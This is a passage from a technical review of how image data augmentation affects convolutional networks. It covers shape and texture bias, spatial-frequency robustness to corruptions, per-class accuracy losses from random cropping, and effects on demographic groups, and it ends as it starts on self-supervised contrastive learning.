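| Sobel filter (keeps mainly edges) | 24.8% | 25.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 29.6% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 33.3% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 42.2% | 75.6% |

Noise, which hides fine texture but not large outlines, had the largest effect with both kinds of crop. Colour distortion had the second-largest effect and did not lower accuracy.

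Rotation lowered shape bias by six points with central crops but made no difference with random crops. Cutout lowered it by five points with central crops. Both probably work like small crops. A quarter turn changes the orientation of an outline more than the look of fur, and Cutout hides part of the outline. Random crops already make shape unreliable, which would explain why adding either augmentation to them didn't lower shape bias further.

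The effects add up. In another series, each network had all the augmentations of the one before it plus one more change:

| Training | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + Gaussian blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
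| + Gaussian noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + minimum crop area of 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + augmenting 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last two networks classify conflict images by shape more often than by texture, without any training on stylised images. The number of shape matches more than tripled, so the higher score doesn't just reflect a loss of texture recognition. Making the crops less aggressive produced the largest single increase, 12.6 points. The paper gives the same three shape and texture figures in the blur row as for noise alone, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. Noise still ranks above blur in the central-crop results.

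The gain in shape bias came with a 5.5-point drop in ImageNet accuracy. Most of that drop followed the change to larger crops, whereas colour distortion and blur did not lower accuracy in this series. Longer training lowered accuracy further, which fits Chou's finding that long training works best with small crops. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes improved by 5.7 points with colour distortion alone and then levelled off, even though shape bias kept rising.

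A higher shape bias doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Among 16 architectures that Hermann and colleagues trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Shape bias also increased with a higher learning rate, which makes each change to the weights larger. They suggest that a higher learning rate makes training noisier, with an effect similar to adding noise to the images. Models trained with different recipes can therefore differ in shape bias for reasons other than augmentation.

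A higher shape bias also does not necessarily make a network's mistakes more like people's. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021), a vision transformer had a higher shape bias than a ResNet, and further training with the augmentations from the single-augmentation experiment raised the shape bias of both. Tuli and colleagues compared which images the networks and people got wrong, and which wrong categories they chose. After the extra training, the ResNet's errors resembled human errors less than before, while the resemblance did not change significantly for the transformer.

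### Spatial frequency

Shape and texture are hard to separate cleanly, so some researchers describe what networks use in terms of *spatial frequency*. A picture of N by N pixels can be written as a sum of wave patterns of the form

cos(2π(ux + vy)/N + φ)

where u and v are the numbers of cycles across the width and height, and φ shifts the wave sideways. Waves with few cycles have a low frequency and describe gradual changes, such as the one from a bright sky to a dark lake. Waves with many cycles have a high frequency and describe fine detail, such as the barbs of a feather. A sharp outline contains both.

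Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the strength of each wave by

exp(−2π²σ²(u² + v²)/N²)

In an image 224 pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels keeps about 97.5% of the strength of a horizontal wave with 4 cycles across the image, but only 0.7% for a wave with 56 cycles, which repeats every four pixels. Gaussian noise adds about the same amount at every frequency. Because low frequencies are much stronger than high ones in photographs, the noise masks fine detail and barely affects the rest.

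*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks could learn from either low or high spatial frequencies alone. A network trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, got more than 30% right. With only high frequencies, which people can hardly see in the filtered pictures, accuracy was above 50%. Augmentation can influence which of these cues a network relies on.

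Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested it on corruptions from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet test photographs with simulated noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They also tested a network trained with a version of AutoAugment that left out brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark contains both.

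| Test images | Crops and flips only | With Gaussian noise | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| Zoom blur | 36.6% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

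Training with added noise raised accuracy on noisy images by almost 25 points, but lowered it by about 10 points in fog and 9 points at low contrast. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail relies more on those frequencies, so it loses more accuracy when they change. To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues added single waves of known frequency to the images. The noise-trained networks made fewer errors than ordinary ones when the wave had a high frequency, and more when its frequency was very low. Removing high frequencies from an ordinary network's input had a similar effect, improving results on noise and blur but worsening them on fog and low contrast.

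Frequency isn't the whole explanation, because training with noise that had the same frequencies as fog made networks worse at classifying foggy images. On CIFAR-10 images with the densest fog, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because they carry so much of the information in photographs.

AutoAugment improved results on noise, fog and contrast but lowered accuracy on zoom blur. The improvements suggest that using varied transformations lessens the trade-off.

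### Robustness to what the augmentation resembles

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, they trained ResNet-50 with carefully tuned Gaussian noise and speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels. The network matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, including on corruptions absent from training. Choosing the noise distribution that made the network err most improved the results further. This is compatible with the trade-off, because average performance can rise while performance on some corruptions falls. In the table above, noise training raised the average by 6.5 points despite losses on fog and contrast.

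A benchmark's average score also depends on which corruptions it includes. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, defined a distance between augmentations and corruptions and found that networks did better on corruptions close to the augmentations used in training. Networks trained with recent augmentation methods were considerably less robust to new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore partly reflect a chance similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions.

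Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, suggest the same reason for the success of AugMix and AutoAugment on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Their own method, which doesn't imitate corruptions, first finds the frequencies that an existing network needs to recognise each class. During training, it filters some images to keep only the frequencies important for a different class, which makes those frequencies less specific to one class. Filtering half the images raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.5% to 81.4%. AugMix alone reached 83.5%, and the two methods together reached 84.6%. Since they combined well, they probably don't work in exactly the same way.

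Augmentation remains one of the main ways to make networks robust to corruption, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). But most of the evidence comes from photographs of objects, and other kinds of images can need a different balance of frequencies. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where texture is the core cue, such as classifying fabrics, types of ground and tissue under a microscope. Networks trained on these images relied mostly on a few very low frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects, even though higher frequencies were more informative.

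When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on foggy ones. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%. Removing frequencies from every image is a form of preprocessing, so these results don't measure the effect of augmentation. But they suggest that heavy noise or blur is a poor choice for tasks that benefit from removing low frequencies, since it would hide the fine patterns the network should learn.

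### Does a shape bias make networks robust?

Training on stylised images raised shape bias and reduced errors on corrupted images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both photographs and stylised images, and its corruption error on ImageNet-C was 69.3, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training (lower is better, and the scale is relative to a reference network). They attributed the improvement to shape bias, because shape stays visible when noise or snow hides texture. But stylised images also vary widely in colour and surface pattern, and this variety could be the cause.

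Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated the two explanations. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. One network started on stylised images and another on edge maps, which are black-and-white outline drawings of the photographs and contain shape but no texture or variety of style. Both then continued on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs.

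Of 400 conflict images, an ordinary network classified 63 by shape, a network trained on stylised images 144, and one trained on edge maps 155. If shape bias caused robustness, the edge-trained network should have been at least as robust as the style-trained one. But training on stylised images consistently helped against corruptions, while training on edge maps did not. The most robust network was trained on stylised edge maps blended with the original photographs. Its shape bias was much lower than that of a network trained on stylised edge maps alone, because the blending restored the natural textures.

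Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variation in style produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. Their experiment used a small network and few classes, but its design is stronger than that of earlier comparisons because it changes shape bias without adding stylistic variety.

In a further experiment, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the weights that rescale and shift the responses of its feature detectors. Adjusting them on stylised images increased shape bias considerably, and adjusting them on corrupted images increased robustness. The network must already have had suitable detectors, but they had little influence on its answers. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues had found that a simple classifier could identify the shape in 66.2% of conflict images from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, although the network itself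 rarely answered by shape. Some augmentations may therefore change how a network weighs its features more than which features it learns.

Measuring such effects reliably takes many training runs. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training of ResNet-50 with seven methods for reducing texture bias, and trained each network ten times. Accuracy on unusual images varied greatly between runs and even between epochs. On line drawings, ordinary training reached 32.6% when they picked the epoch with the best test result, but only 22.6% when they picked it by accuracy on ordinary photographs, as a fair test requires. Researchers who report only one run, or the best epoch, can easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

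On the datasets that none of the methods had imitated in training, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. Training on stylised images still raised accuracy on line drawings from 22.6% to 58.4% and on sketches from 56.0% to 70.2%, far more than the variation between runs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 73.8% to 55.9% and made no difference on silhouettes. The statistical test ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks, so large gains on some datasets can be offset by losses on others. Kalischek and colleagues warn that failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal. Their results count against a general benefit from reducing texture bias, but not against benefits on particular kinds of images.

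### Are ordinary networks biased towards texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question the cue-conflict test itself. They have three objections to how it works:

- The texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the texture category may not rest on texture.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears only once. This gives the texture category a stronger signal.
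- People answered by clicking on icons that show the silhouettes of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

The first objection also applies to the augmentation results. The conflict images take on the colours of the texture picture as well as its texture, so colour distortion may have reduced texture matches partly by making networks rely less on colour.

Their alternative is to remove one cue at a time and measure the remaining accuracy. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They disrupted large-scale shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the patches. They disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear, in the same way with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty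 people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
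| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape harmed an ordinary ResNet-50 far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture.

The columns are only roughly comparable because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling 36 patches left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration isolates one cue perfectly. Still, each shuffled patch is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture intact, so a network that needed only texture should have done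 much better than 28%.

Comparisons within a column are safer because the alteration is the same for every network. With the same architecture, a modern training recipe raised the accuracy left after local shuffling from 28% to 62%. That recipe combines stronger augmentation with longer training and other regularisation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Some modern augmentations, such as Cutout, also resemble the alterations in the test.

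How much a network relies on each cue also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with random resized crops and flips on several kinds of images. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on satellite images more on texture. An augmentation that usefully reduces reliance on colour in animal photographs could therefore remove the main evidence in a photograph of a skin lesion.

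By 2026, the dispute was about how to build a better test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed the conflict images to 88 people and asked them to identify either the shape or the texture. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement, so many of the images evidently don't show a recognisable texture. Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias score for being a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

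Their replacement uses 6,000 new images, each with only one cue. Ten categories, such as clocks, provide the shapes, and ten others, such as strawberries, provide the textures. For each image, they look at where the correct class stands in the network's ranking of all its classes. If the correct class has rank rᵢ for image i, the network's sensitivity to a cue is the average over the N images with that cue:

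sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

The correct class contributes 1 if it ranks first and 1/2 if it ranks second. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, while the cue-conflict test gave 0.77.

Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Augmentations that distort texture moved networks significantly towards shape in both tests, as did methods that mix pairs of images or mask regions, such as Mixup and CutMix. Measuring the two sensitivities separately showed that the mixing and masking methods had made the networks better at using both shape and texture, which the ratio hides. Across the 32 networks, higher sensitivity to either cue correlated with higher ImageNet accuracy.

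A weakness of the new test is that it measures only how well a network recognises each cue alone, because its shapes and textures come from different categories. A network could recognise both equally well yet follow texture whenever the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also judged the tests partly by whether the results matched their expectations. They expected no change from adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations computed to mislead the network. When the cue-conflict test showed a shift towards shape, they counted this against the test. But Yin and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies, so the shift could be real.

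The finding that ordinary networks depend mostly on texture is much less secure than it was in 2018. The effects of augmentation are better supported where different tests agree, as they do for augmentations that distort texture. The evidence on the effects of random cropping is weaker, because neither Burgert and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared random with central crops. Outside the cue-conflict test, the best evidence on cropping comes from Hermann and colleagues, who found that accuracy on sketches rose by only 1.1 points when they raised the minimum crop area to 64%, compared with 5.7 points when they added colour distortion.

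## Why does augmentation lower accuracy on some classes?

Random cropping raises a network's average accuracy but lowers it on a minority of classes, mostly those that closely resemble another class. A tight crop can make a photograph from one class look like a typical photograph from another, and the network then confuses the two. Part of the reported loss isn't real, because many ImageNet photographs show more than one kind of object but carry only one label. The evidence of harm to groups of people is much weaker than the evidence for classes.

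### Barn spiders and academic gowns

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with minimum crop areas from 100%, which leaves the image nearly whole, down to the usual 8%. They trained 20 networks per setting and measured accuracy on each class. Average accuracy rose as the minimum area shrank, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so each drop amounts to 11 photographs.

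These are extreme cases. For each class, Balestriero and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that cropping had raised its accuracy. At the 99% confidence level, they could reject it for 26 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would produce at most about ten rejections. At the 95% level, they could reject it for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, but only 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny.

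The effect can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the networks trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% as the crops used in the ImageNet training got stronger. Somebody who picks a pretrained network by its average ImageNet accuracy could end up with one that does badly on the species they care about, though one species out of 10,000 is little evidence of how often this happens.

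Weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't alter the images, also helped some classes and hurt others. So did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Augmentation is therefore not the only technique that affects classes unevenly, and the content of the crops can't fully explain these effects.

Balestriero and colleagues proposed that the same crop preserves the label for some classes but not for others. They tested six trained networks on cropped photographs. On average, the networks began to fail when a crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy started to drop at around 50%. Strong cropping thus leaves some classes with fewer usable training examples than others, even if the original dataset was balanced.

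### How much of the loss comes from the labels?

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although a photograph of a graduate may show both an academic gown and a mortarboard. If the label is "academic gown", a network that answers "mortarboard" is marked wrong even though the photograph shows one. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the experiment with a second set of labels, in which human annotators had marked every class that fits a photograph. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any of these labels.

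They trained ten ResNet-50 networks for each of ten minimum crop areas, all for 88 epochs. For each class they computed the loss as

loss = highest accuracy at any crop setting − accuracy at a minimum crop area of 8%

| | Original labels | Multiple labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that lose more than 4 points | 83 | 37 |
| Average loss of the 50 classes worst hit by the original labels | about 5 points | about 1 point |

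Accuracy on the barn spider class fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels as the minimum crop area decreased from 70% to 8%. Under the new labels, which allow multiple labels per image, accuracy on that class was highest with the strongest crops.

The drop from five points to one makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the 50 classes in that comparison are the ones that did worst when scored with the original labels. Some other classes do worse when scored with the multiple labels, and 37 classes still lose more than four points, though none loses more than 11. The formula also slightly overstates the loss in both columns, because it compares one setting with the best of ten, so random variation alone makes the result positive.

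### How a wheel becomes a car

To find out where the lost images go, Kirichenko and colleagues computed a *confusion rate* for pairs of classes. For classes k and l, it is the share of the images of class k that the network assigns to class l:

CR(k→l) = (number of images of class k classified as l) / (number of images of class k)

If the network classifies 6 of 50 frying pans as woks, the confusion rate from "frying pan" to "wok" is 12%. If this rate rises as the minimum crop area falls, cropping is making the two classes harder for the network to tell apart.

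Their example of the mechanism is a car and a wheel, and it runs as follows:

1. With mild cropping, a training image labelled "car" nearly always shows most of a car, and a close-up of a wheel nearly always has the label "wheel".
2. With strong cropping, some crops from car photographs contain little besides a wheel. They keep the label "car".
3. The network now receives similar pictures with two different labels and, as with rotated 6s and 9s, divides the probability between them according to how often each occurs.
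4. If the label "car" is more common among such pictures, the network answers "car" when it sees a real photograph of a wheel.

Suppose the car and wheel classes have the same number of photographs, and a certain view of a wheel makes up 20% of the crops from car photographs but only 10% of the crops from wheel photographs, because most wheel crops zoom in on the spokes. The best estimate of the probability that this view is labeled "wheel" is then 10/(10 + 20), or one third. The car class loses little accuracy, since a whole car still looks different from every other class.

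Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions of the classes that lost the most accuracy into four types, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. The overlap in the table is the share of images with one of the two labels for which the other label is also correct.

| Type of confusion | Share of confusions | Example | Rise in confusion rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
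| Fine-grained | 53% | frying pan → wok | 3.4 points | 9% |
| Co-occurring | 21% | academic gown → mortarboard | 18.4 points | 72% |
| Ambiguous | 16% | sunglass → sunglasses | 13.0 points | 87% |
| Unrelated | 10% | bath towel → pillow | 4.4 points | 0% |

Ambiguous pairs are practically the same class under two names, and crop strength only affects which name the network predicts more often. Accuracy lost on "sunglass" is gained on "sunglasses", and no user is worse off. Co-occurring objects are more troublesome. A crop from a photograph labelled "mortarboard" may show only the gown, which teaches the network to call a gown a mortarboard even when there is no hat in the image. That answer is still wrong when an image can have several correct labels. Unrelated pairs are the rarest and produce the oddest mistakes, such as classifying muzzles as sandals.

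Other transformations make different pairs of classes harder to tell apart. RandAugment and colour jitter mostly affected pairs that differ in colour or texture. In a vision transformer, RandAugment raised average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. On CIFAR-100, mixup increased confusion mainly between classes in the same broader category.

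### Which class needs weaker crops?

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping harmed, accuracy on those classes still fell about as fast as before. They suspected that augmenting most of the training set changes the whole network, including how it classifies images from the unaugmented classes.

Kirichenko and colleagues instead concluded from the failure that the car class, not the wheel class, needs weaker crops, because the pictures that mislead the network about wheels come from car photographs. Leaving wheel photographs uncropped removes none of those pictures and reduces the variety of the wheel images.

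To find the classes that networks wrongly assign other classes' images to, they counted two kinds of mistake. A false positive for "car" is an image of something else that the network calls a car, and a false negative is a car that it calls something else. They picked the 10, 30 or 50 classes whose false positives had increased most under strong cropping. For each of these classes, they chose the minimum crop area that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives combined, and they kept the minimum at 8% for all other classes. Then they trained new networks from scratch.

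| Cropping | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Minimum of 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Weaker crops for 10 absorbing classes | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
| Weaker crops for 30 absorbing classes | 76.70% | 55.48% | 77.82% |
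| Weaker crops for 50 absorbing classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Sparing the harmed classes from strong crops lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. Weakening the crops of 50 absorbing classes instead raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.4 points (which the paper rounds to 2.5) and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. This supports the overlap explanation, since changing the crops of one set of classes improved accuracy on another.

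However, the policy recovers slightly less than half of the 5.2 points that the harmed classes would gain if every class had weak crops. Even that gain is probably slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and crop settings from mistakes on the validation images, then measured the improvement on validation images too. In a small vision transformer, changing the augmentation for just ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed ones from 52.3% to 55.5%. Applying the policy only in five extra epochs at the end of ordinary training didn't help, possibly because the network had already memorised its training images.

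*Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification* (2025) proposes a rule that looks at class size instead of confusions. It gives each class the weight

w = N/(n·C)

where N is the number of training images, n the number in that class and C the number of classes. The program multiplies the strength of its rotations, scalings and shifts by w, so a class with two thirds of the average number of images gets rotations of up to 45 degrees instead of 30. Small classes do need more variety, as Zhou and colleagues found with Japanese characters. But a rule based on size alone can also strengthen the augmentation of a class that absorbs its neighbours. ImageNet gives some reason for caution: 104 of its classes have fewer than the usual 1,300 training photographs, and strong cropping lowered their average accuracy by 0.6 points.

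### Clothes, small photographs and other architectures

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They cropped a square of fixed size from a random place in each training picture and enlarged it to the original 32 by 32 pixels. They repeated the training with progressively smaller squares, running it four times at each size.

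In all three datasets, the classes differed widely in how much cropping they tolerated. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when cropping removed 36% of each side's length. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when 10% was removed, and was nearly zero at 43%, when the remaining square was 18 pixels wide and covered about a third of the picture. Part of a coat looks much like part of a shirt or dress, while a cropped sandal is still recognisable.

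Accuracy falls far more steeply here than in any ImageNet result, partly because of the experiment's design. A random resized crop with a minimum size of 8% still shows the network many nearly complete objects. In this experiment, every training image was cropped to the same size, so at the strongest settings the network saw only fragments in training and then had to classify whole coats. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy peaked at 76.4% with 10% of the image removed and fell to about 21% with 70% removed. The experiment confirms that classes differ in how much cropping they tolerate, but its numbers don't apply to ordinary training recipes.

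Angelakis and Rass also compared architectures on the clothing pictures. EfficientNetV2S, another convolutional network, behaved much like ResNet-50, although accuracy on dresses started to fall sharply at 30% instead of 40%. With a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, accuracy still fell sharply, but later, at 47% instead of 40% for dresses and at 30% instead of 23% for coats. The transformer's best accuracy was also slightly lower. Leaving out horizontal flips moved the best crop for sandals from 36% to 40%, but this difference means little because it is a single step in the series of crop sizes.

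### Pose, size and lighting

A network can also do worse on some images within a class, for instance on birds photographed from behind. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had people annotate all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for 16 such factors, including pose, size, lighting and background. An annotator saw each photograph next to three typical ones from its class and marked how it differed. For each factor, the researchers compared the network's error rate on the photographs where it was the main difference with its error rate on all photographs:

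error ratio = (1 − accuracy on the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. A vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy had ratios slightly above 2 for photographs with unusual textures, hidden objects or unusual subtypes such as rare breeds, so it got about a third of those photographs wrong.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50 networks for 80 epochs with three augmentations at varying strength. Each one improved the ratio for some factors and worsened it for others:

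| Stronger augmentation | Ratio improves for | Ratio worsens for |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop | pose, partly visible objects, pattern | subtype, small objects |
| Colour jitter | colour, lighting, large objects | pose |
| Gaussian blur | texture, colour, subtype | pose |

The gain from cropping for partly visible objects is expected. The loss on small objects fits Touvron and colleagues' finding that random resized crops make objects look larger in training than in testing, so an object that is already small in the test photograph is even further from the sizes in the training images. Nobody has a good explanation for why colour jitter makes unusual poses harder to recognise.

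The ratio of a factor's error to the overall error can rise even when the network makes fewer mistakes on that factor. If the overall error falls from 30% to 24% and the error on small objects from 45% to 40%, the ratio for small objects rises from 1.5 to 1.67. Some factors are also rare. Pose was the main difference in 15,031 photographs, but darker lighting was in only 123 and brighter lighting in only 45. Across 209 existing networks, overall accuracy largely predicted accuracy on each factor, and methods such as CutMix and AutoAugment brought no significant improvement on individual factors.

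### Does augmentation harm groups of people?

None of these experiments measured harm to people. Barn spiders and coats are classes, not groups of people, and the ImageNet-X annotations don't identify anyone's age or gender. A group of people usually spans several classes, and one class can include several groups, as when older and younger patients both have pneumonia. Measuring harm to a group therefore requires separate information about who is in each picture.

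The darkness of an image can't stand in for information about skin tone. *CAMEO* (2026) tried to sort photographs of skin conditions by skin tone using the measured darkness of each image, but dropped the comparison after inspection showed that the "dark" photographs were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise seven expressions in 11,512 photographs of faces labelled by race, gender and age. They trained it with and without augmentation, which consisted of small crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees, flips and a contrast adjustment. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven expressions.

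| Group | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| African-American | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Asian | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| Aged 0–3 | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| Aged 4–19 | 59.5% | 61.1% |
| Aged 20–39 | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Aged 40–69 | 65.0% | 73.8% |
| Aged 70 and over | 51.3% | 60.8% |

Augmentation raised accuracy for every group in the table, but the gaps remained. The lowest accuracy for any racial group was 88.1% of the highest without augmentation and 88.8% with it. For age groups, this ratio fell from 77.7% to 75.8%, mainly because accuracy rose so much for the youngest children. That gain is unreliable because the test set had only two angry and three frightened children under four.

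On a much larger set of celebrity photographs, augmentation barely changed the accuracy of smile detection, which went from 93.5% to 93.6% for women and from 91.8% to 91.2% for men. Differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs.

A benchmark from 2026, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, repeated its training runs and so gives an idea of that variation. It compared the gap in accuracy between groups on four collections of photographs of people, in percentage points with standard deviations:

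| Dataset | Ordinary training | RandAugment | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6.76 ± 0.34 | 6.80 ± 0.44 | 6.90 ± 0.29 |
| UTKFace | 2.26 ± 0.65 | 2.34 ± 0.59 | 2.50 ± 0.36 |
| FairFace | 0.87 ± 0.51 | 1.44 ± 0.62 | 1.93 ± 0.28 |
| FACET | 4.31 ± 1.13 | 3.78 ± 0.97 | 4.33 ± 1.43 |

Mixup widened the gap on FairFace, the only change that clearly exceeded the variation between runs. In the other cases, augmentation changed the gaps little.

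A study of chest X-rays had a more hopeful result. Networks can recognise a patient's race, age and sex from these images, and may use these attributes as shortcuts to a diagnosis. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) made the attributes harder to detect by distorting 194,359 X-rays with rotations of up to 90 degrees, strong shears, scaling and a fisheye effect. They report that the gap in error rate shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes.

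The absolute changes are small. The racial gap fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points and the gap between the sexes from 2.7 to 2.1, with uncertainty intervals several points wide. The gaps for age and sex grew slightly when measured by how well the network ranks ill patients above healthy ones.

The pattern also fits the proposed explanation poorly. The distortions made race much harder to recognise but hardly affected the recognition of sex. If the network had depended on demographic shortcuts, the racial gap should have shrunk most and the gap between the sexes least, but the opposite happened. The same method about halved the gap between age groups in detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, but that dataset had only 272 patients.

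*Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024) studied networks that outline organs on abdominal scans and found that standard rotation, scaling and deformation did not make up for differences in age and sex between the training and test patients. These transformations vary the scans of patients in the dataset but can't supply the anatomy of patients missing from it.

Generated images might fill that gap. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 artificial scan slices, balanced by age and sex, to 40,000 real ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score of the worst-performing group out of ten rose from 0.17 to 0.31, and the average across the groups rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

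## What biases do augmentations build into self-supervised models?

Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled images, and in many leading methods augmentation replaces the labels. The network learns to give two altered copies of a photograph similar embeddings, so it can discard whatever the alterations change. Random colour changes can therefore make it discard colour information that helps to identify species, and random crops can make it group birds by the water behind them. With enough training images, most hand-chosen alterations are not needed for accuracy, but leading models still use them.

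### Learning from pairs of views

The program draws two random transformations and applies both to the same photograph. The network turns each of the resulting *views* into an embedding and scales it to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings then measures their similarity, from −1 to 1. The usual contrastive loss is

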